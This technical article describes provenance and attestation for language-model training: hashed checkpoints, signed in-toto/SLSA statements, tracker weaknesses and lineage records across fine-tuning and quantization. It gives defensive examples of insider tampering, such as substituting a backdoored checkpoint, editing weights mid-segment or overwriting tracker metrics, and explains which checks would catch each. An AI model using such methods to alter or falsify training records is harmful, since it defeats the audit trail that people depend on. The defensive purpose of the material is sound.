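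Machines fail without warning, so the platform has to hash every checkpoint when the job saves it. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters. At four bytes each, plus two Adam averages of the same size, a checkpoint is about 4.5 TB. One processor core hashing 1 GB per second would need an hour and a quarter, but the machines already save checkpoints in pieces, and a thousand cores could hash the pieces in about five seconds. Retention is a bigger problem, because the K2-Horizon team deletes most checkpoints over time and usually keeps one for every 5,000 steps. If the checkpoint at a segment boundary is deleted, its digest still links the records, but nobody can re-run training from that point.

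Whenever a person changes something, the trainer also needs an intervention record with the change, the step and the reason. The engineer who proposes the change signs the record, and a second person reviews and signs it before the platform starts the next segment. *K2-Horizon* already separates routine, automatic restarts from deliberate changes by people, and only the deliberate changes need a reviewer. With its 20 manual changes and 12 reversions of faulty code, the smaller ByteDance run would have needed about one review every three days, and the larger run about three every two days.

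The stated cause of a restart does not show whether anything changed. ByteDance's system holds minor code updates until the next failure and applies them during recovery, so a restart logged as a GPU failure may also introduce new code. A verifier therefore has to compare the code and settings before and after every restart. For changes that should affect only speed, ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind a few steps and check that the loss repeats bit for bit. The result of this check would be useful evidence in an intervention record, although a short test would not expose code that activates later.

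If each segment counts as a separate build, L3 requires a fresh environment every time. ByteDance avoids this by patching code in place. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, a full relaunch took 768 seconds and an in-place update took 65. For 20 code changes in a three-month run, full relaunches would add about four hours, which seems a reasonable delay in exchange for a fresh environment each time.

Rollbacks turn the chain into a tree, because several segments can start from the same checkpoint. The trainer should keep the records of abandoned branches. Otherwise it could run a segment many times with different data and disclose only the attempt it liked. Branches can also merge. After pretraining, training of K2-Horizon's largest model continued from the average of four checkpoints, so the averaging step needs its own attestation with those checkpoints as inputs.

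Training jobs on the largest clusters may continue through failures instead of restarting, so segments could not end at restarts. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes and that restarting everything would take up to 10 minutes. Their system instead drops the group of GPUs that contains the fault and continues with the rest until that group can rejoin. The amount of data in each step then depends on how many groups took part. A trainer using this method would have to end segments at scheduled checkpoints and record which groups contributed to each step, accounting for about 80 failures a day.

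### A run in three segments

An example run has 100,000 steps, with four million tokens per batch. A GPU fails at step 40,130, and the platform restarts the job from the checkpoint at step 40,000. At step 71,100 the loss spikes. One engineer proposes going back to step 71,000, skipping the next 250 batches (a billion tokens) and halving the learning rate, and another engineer approves the proposal. The table lists the accepted segments, with each digest shortened to four characters.

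| Segment | Steps | Batches | Starting digest | Ending digest | Code | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–40,000 | 1–40,000 | 9e02 | 51bc | A | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 40,001–71,000 | 40,001–71,000 | 51bc | c7d4 | A | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 71,001–100,000 | 71,251–100,250 | c7d4 | 08fa | A | 0.00015 |

A verifier starts from the released checkpoint, 08fa, and works back. If an insider had replaced the checkpoint at step 40,000 with a backdoored copy while the cluster was down, segment 2 would start from a digest other than 51bc, and the chain would break. If an engineer had used the GPU failure to slip in a new data loader, segment 2 would list code B with no approved intervention to explain it. Skipping 400 batches instead of 250 would make segment 3 begin at batch 71,401, which contradicts the approved change. Omitting segment 2 would leave a gap in the steps and two digests that do not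 match.

An engineer with root access, or unrestricted control of a machine, can avoid all these checks by tampering in the middle of a segment. At step 55,000 the engineer could edit the weights in memory, or make the data loader return different text while reporting the scheduled batch numbers. The job would continue and save its checkpoint at step 71,000, the platform would sign the digest of the altered weights, and every boundary would match. Hardware faults show how small such a change can be, and a deliberate edit could be subtler. Salpekar and colleagues traced one case of silent corruption to 32 parameters out of two trillion, and say that such problems took hours to days to track down.

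Root access to the signing service is worse, because whoever has it can sign any history. L3 protects the key from tenants but not from administrators, and in a laboratory the same engineers may fill both roles. A trainer can separate the roles by giving the research team no rights over the control plane. It can also grant root access to training machines only for a limited time, with two approvals and a session recording sent directly to a machine the engineer does not control. At the top level, the first SLSA drafts similarly required access to be rare, logged and approved by several people. Version 1.2 leaves such controls to a possible future track. A separate draft, SLSA's *Build Environment track*, is meant to let users validate the platform's own components.

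Shorter segments reduce how much training an auditor must re-run to look for tampering between checkpoints, but they do not prevent it. Separating the roles constrains individual employees much more than it constrains the company, which appoints the administrators and could tell them to sign an invented chain.

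## Experiment trackers and metadata stores as training records

Most teams already record some of the details that a segment's attestation requires, using an experiment tracker, which is a database for comparing runs. Popular trackers include MLflow, which is open source, and Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial service. Metadata stores do a similar job for whole pipelines. ML Metadata, a library that Google wrote and Kubeflow Pipelines adopted, stores each file as an artifact, each step as an execution, and the connections between them as events. OpenLineage is a shared format for messages that report that a job has started, finished or failed and list the datasets it read and wrote.

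### What the record of a run contains

A researcher adds a few lines to the training script, which sends entries to a tracking server while it runs. In MLflow, a run has parameters such as the batch size, metrics such as the loss at each step, and tags, which are free-form labels. MLflow also stores start and end times, the name of the file that launched the run and, in some setups, the Git commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. Each dataset entry has a name, a source, a digest and often a list of columns, and each saved model comes with a list of the software packages it needs. W&B stores similar fields, plus the command that launched the run.

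The commit hash covers only committed code. If an engineer changes a line and launches the job without committing the change, the hash identifies a different version from the one that ran. MLflow can save uncommitted changes as a diff, using a feature designed for applications built on language models.

Parameters are usually logged at the start of a run, metrics throughout and evaluation scores near the end. Nearly all of them come from the training script, so they are self-reported. The caller also supplies the timestamps in MLflow's *REST API*, so a script could log a result today with last month's date. Lineage links can depend on the programmer too. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration* describes training software in which programmers declare a file's inputs by writing a function that returns the inputs' addresses. If they forget an input, the lineage graph lacks that link.

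Spoczynski and colleagues object that trackers typically provide only unauthenticated metadata. Someone who receives a copy of a run's record cannot tell whether an entry came from the job, from an engineer who corrected it later, or from an intruder.

### Editing and deletion

MLflow protects parameters and metrics better than tags. The server rejects any attempt to change a parameter after a script has written it, and it adds new metric values without replacing old ones. Users can overwrite tags even after the run ends. MLflow uses a tag to store the Git commit that identifies the code, as Netherton noted in *Filter mlflow runs by commit id* (2022), and the API's documentation does not exempt that tag from overwriting.

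The protection for metrics also has a gap, because MLflow returns only each metric's most recently timestamped value when a user requests a run. If a run ended with an accuracy of 0.84 and someone later adds 0.91, the request returns 0.91, and the original figure appears only in the metric's full history.

The server enforces these rules, so an administrator can get around them by editing its database directly. MLflow 3.17 introduced separate permissions for runs, including explicit denials, but administrators cannot set them for an individual run, so these permissions cannot freeze one finished run while leaving the rest of the experiment open.

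W&B allows more changes. Its *Export data* page explains how to alter the settings and summary metrics of a finished run, and one example sets an earlier run's accuracy to 0.9. Users have good reasons to do this, such as adding a setting nobody logged at the time. But a reader who sees only the current value cannot tell a correction from a falsification.

Users can also delete whole runs. MLflow marks a run as deleted, and users can restore it until someone purges it. A blogger who writes as claudia found that the purge command removes every run marked as deleted, even when the user names only a few. W&B users have seven days to restore a deleted run, according to W&B's *How can I recover deleted runs*. If they also chose to delete its artifacts, those cannot be recovered, even if the run is restored, according to W&B's *Delete runs*. W&B gives runs random identifiers, so a missing run leaves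 no gap in a sequence. Lineage services can also be vulnerable to deletion. Google Cloud's *gcloud datalineage runs delete* describes a command that deletes a run and all its lineage events.

An audit log, which lists who did what and when, could make up for much of this. But an edit can't be reconstructed from the fields listed in W&B's *Audit logging*. An entry can show that a user updated a run in a particular project at a particular time, but it has no field for the run's identifier or for the old and new values. On W&B's shared cloud service, only enterprise customers get the log, and it leaves out public projects. Langfuse makes monitoring software for language-model applications, and its *Audit Logs* describes a more useful design that keeps the complete state before and after each change. It is also an enterprise feature.

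### Names, paths and short digests

Trackers often identify data too loosely for their records to serve as evidence. MLflow recommends dataset digests of eight characters. Eight hexadecimal characters have about 4.3 billion possible values (32 bits), so an attacker could make that many trivial variations of a small poisoned file and expect one to match the original's digest. Someone who controls the script can simply supply a false digest, because MLflow accepts whatever digest the script supplies and calculates one only if the script supplies none.

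Even a correctly computed digest may not cover all the data. For datasets stored elsewhere, MLflow offers a metadata-only entry whose digest depends on the name, source and columns, so the digest stays the same if the file at that source changes. For large evaluation sets, MLflow hashes only some rows at the beginning and end, so changing an answer in the middle does not affect the digest.

W&B can also track files that stay in the customer's own storage. W&B's *Track external files* explains that W&B then records only details such as the size and an MD5 hash or ETag. If someone has since overwritten a file, the download fails, which reveals the change, but the old bytes are lost unless the customer had turned on versioning in the storage system. An ETag may not be a hash of the contents. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the ETag is the MD5 hash only for files that users upload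 in a single part with a particular type of encryption, and users normally upload large checkpoints in many parts.

### Turning a tracker record into evidence

Most of these weaknesses disappear if the platform, rather than the script, writes the important entries. A job launcher can record the commit it checked out, the container image it started and the settings it passed. The storage system can record the files it served. Spoczynski and colleagues capture metadata this way by connecting Atlas to Kubeflow. Anyscale, which sells a platform for the distributed-computing software Ray, automatically records dataset reads and writes made through Ray's own data functions, but not those a script makes with another library.

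A platform cannot observe some values, such as the loss, that exist only inside the job until the script reports them. The record should therefore separate the platform's observations from the script's reports, so that a verifier can see which fields the script could have falsified.

Every input and output also needs a full SHA-256 digest. AWS can calculate one during an upload. According to Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation*, the tracker stores SHA-256 digests for local files but falls back on ETags for files on ordinary web servers. The storage system should hash files as it serves them, because someone could swap a file after an earlier hash but before the job reads it.

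At the end of each segment, an export service outside the research team's control can read the tracker's record, write it out in a fixed order, and sign its digest in an in-toto statement. The service has to request complete data. W&B returns a sample of 500 points by default, which would omit almost 99% of the loss values for a segment of 40,000 steps. MLflow's standard run request returns only one value per metric, so the service has to request each metric's history separately. MLflow also doesn't allow a logged parameter to change, so if someone lowers the learning rate halfway through, the server rejects the new value. Starting a new tracker run for each segment solves this and gives every export its own complete settings.

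The signed digest then goes into a transparency log. If someone later edits the tracker, its contents will no longer match the logged digest. A deleted record cannot be recovered from its digest, so the export itself should be kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. W&B tells customers subject to HIPAA, an American health-privacy law, to keep audit logs in such storage for at least six years. The platform should also log the start of every run, because otherwise a trainer could hide a run by never exporting it.

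### Adapters for existing records

Several tools can convert the records teams already keep into provenance data. *MLflow2PROV* (Schlegel and Sattler, 2023) presents a program that combines a project's Git history and MLflow runs into one graph. The graph follows PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for linking entities such as files, activities such as training runs, and the people or programs responsible for them. The program can also merge graphs from several projects and combine duplicate people, such as an engineer who used two email addresses. If a commit contains a serious bug, an investigator can follow the graph from that commit to every model that depends on it.

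*yProv4ML* criticizes trackers for using proprietary formats and paying little attention to lineage, and presents a library that writes PROV records during the run instead of extracting them later. Akgül and colleagues regard lineage extraction as raw material for an audit trail, and say cryptographic proofs can add evidence of which batches and updates the trainer actually used. That seems right, because extraction copies any false entry into the lineage graph. If someone has overwritten the commit tag in MLflow, the graph will link the model to the wrong code.

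Sun and Evans's pipeline signs the events themselves. It uses Marquez, an open-source server, for lineage, and adapters put OpenLineage and MLflow events into signed tokens that follow RATS, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation. The pipeline also uses RATS to check the training environment. In tests, it ran certain steps only if the attestations were valid, and it detected stages that nobody had verified or that ran in the wrong order. This design makes the pipeline's history much harder to rewrite afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that the original events are accurate, because a script on an untampered machine can still name the wrong dataset.

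### A run with the wrong dataset version

Suppose a company trains a support assistant on conversations with its customers. Version 3 of the dataset has 212,000 conversations and the digest 6d2f (digests here are shortened to four characters). The company then creates version 4, with the digest b81e, by removing 12,000 conversations with customers who have withdrawn their consent. The settings file names version 4, and the script logs that as a parameter. But the script reads its data from `/data/support/current`, a link that should point to the newest version. Nobody has updated the link on this cluster, so the model trains on version 3.

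The tracker shows no sign of the error. The script used a metadata-only entry, so the dataset's digest does not depend on the conversations. The loss looks normal because 94% of the conversations are the same in both versions.

| How the company keeps the record | Evidence about the dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The script writes it | Version 4, at `/data/support/current` | The error goes unnoticed |
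| The script writes it, and a service signs and logs it | The same | A valid signature on a false entry |
| The platform also records the path | `/data/support/current` | The error goes unnoticed |
| The platform also hashes the files | 6d2f | The digest conflicts with b81e, the manifest's digest for version 4 |

The platform's digest exposes the error when the export service looks up version 4 in the signed data manifest. Hashing the files in the script would also have caught this honest mistake, but a dishonest programmer could have copied b81e from the manifest instead. The signature and log entry make later edits detectable. If one of the 12,000 customers complains and an engineer replaces 6d2f with b81e in the tracker, the edited record will not match the digest in the log.

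### What trackers record that attestations leave out

An attestation chain for a released checkpoint normally covers only the work that led to it. A tracker also records crashed runs, abandoned experiments and the scores of unreleased models. If a model turns out to have memorised the questions in a public test, the attested chain would identify the final training data. The tracker might also contain an earlier run in which someone turned off the filter for test questions and the score jumped, which would help an investigator work out what the team knew and when.

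Evaluation history is easier to interpret if the record shows which questions were used for each score. Since version 3.17, MLflow has recorded the dataset's name and digest with the overall scores when a user tests a logged model on a dataset that MLflow manages. An investigator can then check whether a score rose because the model improved or because the test was easier.

Engineers also use trackers to explain their choices. W&B has a notes field for each run, and Meta published its engineers' logbook of problems during the OPT-175B run. Engineers write such notes quickly and sometimes get them wrong, and they might write less if every note were permanent. Teams can leave the notes editable and include them in each signed export, so later corrections appear as differences between exports. A reason written on the day of the change is more persuasive than one that first appears after a complaint.

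## Writing and signing the provenance statement for a checkpoint

Once a platform has observed a run and hashed its files, it can put the results into an in-toto statement about the finished checkpoint. Suppose the company with the support assistant repairs the link to its dataset and reruns the job, which fine-tunes (trains further) an open base model with eight billion parameters on the 200,000 conversations in version 4. Two passes through the data in batches of 64 take 6,250 steps. When the job ends, a signing service outside the job writes the record below, using SLSA's provenance predicate. Each digest is shortened to four characters here, and short names replace the web addresses that identify formats and platforms.

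```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto-statement-v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "model-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "e19a"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "slsa-provenance-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "fine-tune-v2",
      "externalParameters": {
        "config": "configs/support.yaml",
        "learningRate": "0.00002",
        "seed": "48213"
      },
      "internalParameters": {"accelerator": "H100"},
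      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "base-model", "digest": {"sha256": "40c7"}},
        {"name": "conversations-v4", "digest": {"merkleRoot": "b81e"}},
        {"name": "training-code", "digest": {"gitCommit": "93fa"}},
        {"name": "container-image", "digest": {"sha256": "a2f0"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "isolated-queue"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "job-7716",
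        "startedOn": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-02T20:40:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "training-log", "digest": {"sha256": "d35b"}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

### What each field means

The subject is a manifest with the digests of six files: four weight shards of 4 GB each, a configuration file, and the tokenizer, which converts text into the integers the model reads. Listing every file as a separate subject, as the signing library documented in *model-signing 1.1.1* does, would be riskier. In-toto verifiers match subjects by digest, so a careless verifier might match one genuine shard and accept a model in which someone had replaced another. A single digest for the whole manifest avoids this. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adds that one digest lets other supply chain documents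 refer to the model easily. Users can still check just the files they load, because the manifest lists each file's digest.

The build type names a template for the job and should link to a document that explains how to read the rest of the record. Here the document might say that the job updates all the weights with the Adam optimizer. SLSA advises omitting from the record anything that is the same for every run.

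Verifiers have to check the external parameters, which the engineer chose, and should reject any they do not recognise, so a short list is better. SLSA suggests moving settings into versioned files where possible. In this run the batch size and number of passes are in `support.yaml`, and the digest of the code commit fixes that file's contents. Only the learning rate and seed, which the engineer typed at launch, are listed individually.

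The platform sets the internal parameters, which are optional. A verifier need not check them because it already trusts the platform, but they help anyone who wants to debug or repeat the run.

Resolved dependencies are the files that the job fetched. The data entry has its own digest label because its value is a Merkle root, not the SHA-256 digest of any file, and a tool that treated it as a file digest would report a mismatch. SLSA's format permits such labels, and the build type's document should explain how to compute the value. Completeness is only best-effort, so the job may have used something that isn't listed.

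The builder identity covers the platform and everyone who must be trusted to run it faithfully, including its administrators. It alone determines which build level a verifier can assume. If the cluster also has an interactive queue where researchers can open a shell, that queue needs a different identity, and preferably a different signer. SLSA draws a similar distinction for GitHub Actions, where GitHub's own machines can share one identity but customer-run machines may each need their own.

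The invocation identifier helps an investigator find the job's logs, and the by-products let them verify the contents of files that might matter later. Besides the training log, the company could list the tracker export and the final configuration, with every default filled in, as by-products. SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file.

### Six kinds of training claim

Tan and colleagues sort the claims a trainer can make about a training run into six kinds, and propose issuing them as in-toto predicates tied to the model's digest. Most of the claims fit SLSA's fields. Their short position paper outlines an evaluation but reports no results.

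| Claim | What it includes | Place in SLSA provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Dataset names, versions, digests and sampling policy | Resolved dependencies, except for the sampling policy |
| Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration and commits | Resolved dependencies and external parameters |
| Environment | Container image, lockfiles and library versions | Resolved dependencies |
| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and seeds | External parameters or a versioned settings file |
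| Compute context | Accelerator type, driver and toolchain versions | Internal parameters |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, log checksum and output digests | Metadata, by-products and subject |

The accelerator type fits among the internal parameters. As a precedent, GitLab's *Class* reference page documents code that stores the build machine's processor architecture there. But SLSA does not define a name or a vocabulary for accelerators, so two platforms may describe the same chip differently. A custom predicate would be better if an auditor needs the exact chip to repeat the run.

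SLSA has no field for the sampling order, but the provenance statement can still record it. If the data loader reads the order from a file, that file is an ordinary dependency. For this run, the file would take only 1.6 MB, at four bytes for each of 400,000 positions. If the loader shuffles the data as it runs, the platform can save the resulting order as a by-product. A custom predicate could also state the sampling weights.

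Cluster topology is the number of machines and how they divide the model and each batch. It can affect the final weights even when every setting stays the same. The internal parameters could hold it, but SLSA recommends simple text values there. A layout with several kinds of parallelism is easier to check in a custom predicate with defined fields.

Interventions during training are the hardest part of a run to record in SLSA provenance. Suppose an engineer halves the learning rate at step 3,000. SLSA lets platforms add extension fields, but these must not change the meaning of any other field, because consumers ignore fields they do not recognise. A consumer that ignored a field containing "halved at step 3,000" would treat the rate as 0.00002 throughout. The change does not fit in the build definition either, because SLSA describes that as the information needed to start the build, and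 nobody knew about the change then. The platform should therefore end the segment at step 3,000 and write a new record with the new rate. A custom predicate can hold the reason and the approvals.

### Choosing a format

SLSA recommends its own provenance format for meeting its build levels but does not require it. The format's main advantage is that existing tools can read it. An early proof of concept, *SLSA for Models*, generated provenance in this format for models on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud. A custom in-toto predicate can hold any field, but every verifier needs new code to interpret it. in-toto publishes predicates that its maintainers have vetted and accepts proposals for more. Sigstore's signing tool, Cosign, offers a generic format for data that fits none of them, but the signer and verifier must agree between themselves on what the data means.

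A third option is a C2PA manifest, which lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients of the new model and can also list an earlier checkpoint. This could suit a company that trains on photographs which already have C2PA credentials. However, C2PA's guidance does not yet cover hyperparameters or the security of the training environment. Spoczynski and colleagues chose C2PA for Atlas but found the existing tools for generating manifests automatically poor, so they wrote their own library of about 2,300 lines and modified Sigstore's log to accept the manifests. A separate process created the manifests alongside the training job. The whole system slowed training by less than 8% in tests that fine-tuned fairly small language models.

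Bills of materials are less suitable for this job because, as *Agentic process evidence* points out, they describe what an artifact contains but not the process that produced it.

For the support assistant, the best choice is probably two in-toto statements with the same subject, one using SLSA provenance for the common fields and the other using a custom predicate for the order, topology and interventions. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, GitHub user ralphbean notes that a model's signature, SLSA provenance and bill of materials can all be in-toto statements. Verifiers would have to require both statements, because otherwise the company could withhold the one with the interventions.

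CoSAI proposes reaching this point in stages. At the first stage, a producer signs the model as an opaque file. At the second, signatures link each model to the models and other components it depends on. At the third, structured attestations describe the development process, and software checks them against an organisation's policies. CoSAI also wants producers to sign claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark scores. A consumer decides whose claims to trust, and can withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. However, false claims about private training data are difficult to discover.

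CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which encodes the model's manifest as an in-toto statement and can therefore take additional claims. OMS began with the first stage. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) listed training data sources and hardware among the details they hoped to add. Three months later, CoSAI still expected signed provenance in a future release.

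Signing a provenance statement does not excuse a careless training run. If anything, it makes a false statement harder for the company to disown. CoSAI therefore oversells the legal benefits when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

### Signing with the platform's identity

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could change it before publication. A second signature at publication is still useful as evidence that the model went through the official release process.

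The first signature should come from the platform, not a researcher. The cluster's identity system gives the signing service a token that identifies it. The service uses this token, instead of a developer's login, to get a short-lived Sigstore certificate. It then signs and logs the statement and stores the proof of inclusion beside the model. *Demo 3* shows a similar division of work with a conventional key pair. A Python script trains and uploads a small model, and a separate program, Tekton Chains, generates the signature and attestation.

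Verifiers must specify which identity they expect, since anyone can make a valid signature with their own account. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address and identity provider. That address identifies the account that signed the release, but not the platform that trained the model. SLSA requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) tested a release check that verified signatures but ignored who had signed. It stopped only three of nine manipulations, and it accepted a robustness result that the model's own team had signed.

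The traditional alternative is a long-lived key. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a root key that is kept in tamper-resistant hardware for years and signs model keys that last for months. According to the draft, anyone who obtains the root key can forge the entire chain. A theft also casts doubt on older, genuine signatures unless independent timestamps show that they predate it. Short-lived certificates mostly avoid this problem, but they move the risk to the identity system, because anyone who can get a token in the signing service's name can sign as that service. A long-lived key may still be the practical choice for a cluster with no internet access. OMS supports both approaches, as well as private Sigstore installations.

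The signing certificate is short-lived, and users may check the support assistant years after it expires, so they need evidence that the service signed while the certificate was valid. In the first version of Rekor, Sigstore's log, the time comes from the log's own clock and is not part of the Merkle tree, so Sigstore acknowledges that someone could change it without detection. In version 2, a separate timestamp authority provides the time. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the general release of version 2, with support in Cosign and in the Go, Python and Java clients.

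A log entry also makes it harder for the company to change its account later. If it signs a second statement that names a different dataset for the same checkpoint, both entries remain in the log with their dates. This helps only if verifiers refuse statements that are not in the log. A public log also reveals who signed and when, so competitors could learn when a laboratory finishes its checkpoints. A private log hides this, but outsiders then depend on the company to show everyone the same entries.

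### Hiding sensitive settings

Companies may want to keep some fields secret. Tan and colleagues suggest hashing the random seeds and the compute context, but an outsider can recover a guessable value from an unsalted hash by hashing every candidate and looking for a match. There are only 720 learning rates between 0.00000001 and 1 with two significant digits, and hashing them all takes a fraction of a second. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, which one processor core can try in about seven minutes at ten million hashes per second. The list of common accelerator names is also short enough to try in full.

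Hashing several settings together adds little protection. Combining 720 learning rates with 20 batch sizes, 50 warm-up lengths and 10 possible numbers of passes gives 7.2 million combinations, which an attacker can hash and check in less than a second. The same attack works on the digest of a settings file if the rest of the file follows a public template. Digests of public datasets and base models don't hide which ones were used either, because anyone with a copy can compute the same digest.

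A salted commitment solves the guessing problem in the same way as the salts that protect private documents in a data manifest. For each secret field, the company chooses a random 32-byte salt r and publishes

c = H(r ∘ field name ∘ value)

with a fixed encoding that shows where the name ends and the value begins. Even an outsider who guesses the right learning rate cannot confirm it without r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. To open the commitment, the company gives an auditor r and the value, and the auditor recomputes c.

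Each field needs a new salt in every run. If all the fields shared one, an auditor entitled to see only the learning rate could use that salt to guess the seed. If the company reused a field's salt in its next run, an identical commitment would reveal that the setting had not changed. The company also has to keep the salts safe, because nobody can check a commitment after its salt is lost.

Hidden values conflict with SLSA's rule that consumers must verify external parameters. A customer can confirm that the company committed to some learning rate but cannot check the rate against a policy. The company could therefore publish a statement with commitments in a custom predicate, and give auditors the salts and a full SLSA statement about the same model. The auditors can then confirm that the two statements agree. Customers who see only the public statement have to trust the auditors' report.

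### Common errors

A statement can have a valid signature and still be badly made. Most errors leave some sign that a reviewer can look for.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The training script signs the statement | The certificate names a researcher or the job itself, or the signature is older than the end of the run |
| The manifest omits the tokenizer | The model still passes verification after someone replaces the tokenizer |
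| A dependency has a branch name or version tag but no digest | The same name later leads to different files |
| The code overrides a setting after launch | The training log and the external parameters disagree |
| The company signs one copy of the model and releases a converted one | No statement matches the released files |
| Isolated and interactive queues share a builder identity | Session logs show a shell in a job labelled as isolated |
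| The job reads a file that the record does not list | A repeat run with only the listed inputs fails or behaves differently |

Signing in the training script is the most serious mistake, because any code in the job, including a compromised library, can then use the key. SLSA Build L3 rules this out, but the talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* says most teams that claim to follow SLSA mean Level 2.

The tokenizer is easy to forget because it is tiny compared with the weights. But if an attacker swapped its entries for two words, the model would treat each word as the other, even with its weights untouched. A manifest that covers the whole release, as in OMS, protects against such a swap.

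Undeclared inputs are common. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined public pipelines that use DVC, in which developers declare each stage's inputs by hand. Of 3,969 stages that ran Python code, 54% depended on undeclared local code. In one pipeline for predicting which customers would leave, someone added 13 features to an undeclared settings file. This changed what the training table should contain, but DVC would have reused the old table because no declared input had changed. A provenance statement built from those declarations would also have omitted the settings file.

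Recording the commit of the whole repository prevents this for scripts and settings stored there, but not for a file on a shared drive or a package that the job downloads. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend deriving the list from lineage events that record what the job actually read. Repeating a run from its listed inputs is also a good test of the list, though public pipelines often fail it. Of 40 cases they tried to re-run, five lacked a file and five lacked a software package that nobody had declared.

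Until August 2024, for example, the developers of the pipeline that Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes for property tax did not declare the scripts that each stage ran. In January 2024, one of them corrected a line that affected the statistics on how fairly the model valued homes, and DVC would have kept the old results. Of the 264 commits before the developers declared the scripts, 83 would have reused at least one outdated result, compared with none of the next 141.

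## Linking records across post-training, quantization and format conversion

The support assistant's provenance statement covers one job, but most models go through several jobs, often at different companies, before anyone uses them. According to Google, one team usually trains a large foundation model, a separate team fine-tunes it, and the result then goes into an application. Many people run a compressed copy that someone else made. To learn its history, they need a record of every step and a reliable way to connect the records.

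### Six files with six digests

Suppose the support company switches to an open base model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The company trains the model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then improves its answers with reinforcement learning. Another team trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to improve the model's German, and the company merges the adapter into the model. Finally, the company converts the model to GGUF, the file format that the program llama.cpp reads, and quantizes it, storing each parameter in about four bits instead of 16.

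| Step | Output | Size | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Base model | 140 GB | 3b9e |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model | 140 GB | c50d |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforced model | 140 GB | 17fa |
| Adapter merging | Merged model | 140 GB | e882 |
| Format conversion | 16-bit GGUF file | 140 GB | 6a41 |
| Quantization | 4-bit GGUF file | About 35 GB, plus scaling factors | 94cb |

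The digest changes at every step, because even a conversion that preserves the value of every weight arranges the bytes differently. The base publisher's signature covers digest 3b9e, so it gives no information about 94cb.

CoSAI tells producers to sign every derived model, including quantized ones. But Liu and Tsai note that the party that quantizes a model usually didn't sign the original, so nothing connects the two signatures.

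### Records that point to their parents

To connect the files, each step's record lists the digest of every input and the digest of the signed record that describes how that input came about. The record for the merge would contain:

- output: e882
- first input: model 17fa, from record a6f3
- second input: adapter 5d20, from record 0c9b

The file digests identify only the bytes, so the record digests are needed to identify which account of their history applies. Without the record digests, a trainer that had signed two different statements about 17fa could later present whichever one suited it.

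Because a merge has several parents, the records form a graph. The German adapter was itself trained on top of 17fa, so record a6f3 is a parent of both the adapter and the merged model. The graph can't contain a loop, because a record can include only the digests of records that already exist. If someone discovers a backdoor in the base model, the company can also search its records for everything descended from 3b9e.

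Existing formats differ in how well they record a model with several parents. A C2PA manifest can name several parents as ingredients. Under C2PA's guidance, a company that uses an adapter without merging it can either describe the adapter as a fine-tuned model or list the adapter and the base as two models working together. The first option is shorter but relies on readers knowing that an adapter can't run alone, and C2PA has not yet settled how to represent the combination in the second. In Sharif's draft, each attestation refers to only one previous attestation, so it can't record a merge's second parent. The draft also has no record type for fine-tuning.

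A link between records is only the signer's claim. A company could name a parent with a permissive licence when it started from a restricted model. Digests of individual layers can provide independent evidence if some layers did not change. For example, if the company fine-tuned only the last 20 of 80 layers, the digests of the other 60 should match the parent's. This check doesn't help when training changes every layer. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents software that computes such digests on the GPU, up to 269 times as fast as the paper's CPU baseline.

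### What each step has to record

Every record needs the code, settings and environment that an ordinary training record contains. The table lists what else each step requires.

| Step | Additional contents |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Parent model, data manifest, batch order, and which weights were trainable |
| Reinforcement learning | Starting model, prompts, reward model or scoring program, sampling settings, rollouts and their scores |
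| Distillation | Teacher model, prompts, sampling settings and the teacher's outputs |
| Merging | Every parent, the weight given to each, the merging method and the numerical precision |
| Format conversion | Source model, converter version, tokenizer and chat template |
| Quantization | Source model, calibration data, format of each tensor, tool version and build settings |

In reinforcement learning, the reward model determines which answers the training encourages, so leaving it out of the record is as serious as leaving out a dataset. If the company replaces the reward model partway through training, it should start a new segment.

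An outside supplier may run the reward model and return only scores. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) attaches a cryptographic proof to each score. The proof is tied to the request, the committed weights, the numerical configuration and the verification program. A more generic proof of the same computation remained valid after the researchers substituted six kinds of these details, so recording only that a proof was valid would be inadequate.

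These proofs are too slow to cover every score in a large run. Each took 50 to 206 seconds for reward models with one to eight billion parameters. At 50 seconds each, two million scores would take one machine more than three years. An auditor could instead choose 300 scores at random after the company has committed to all of them, and proving those would take between 4 and 17 hours. The company would also have to train on the scores from the proved calculation, because they are not interchangeable with the ordinary reward model's scores. The proved calculation uses simplified arithmetic and agreed with the ordinary model on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between answers.

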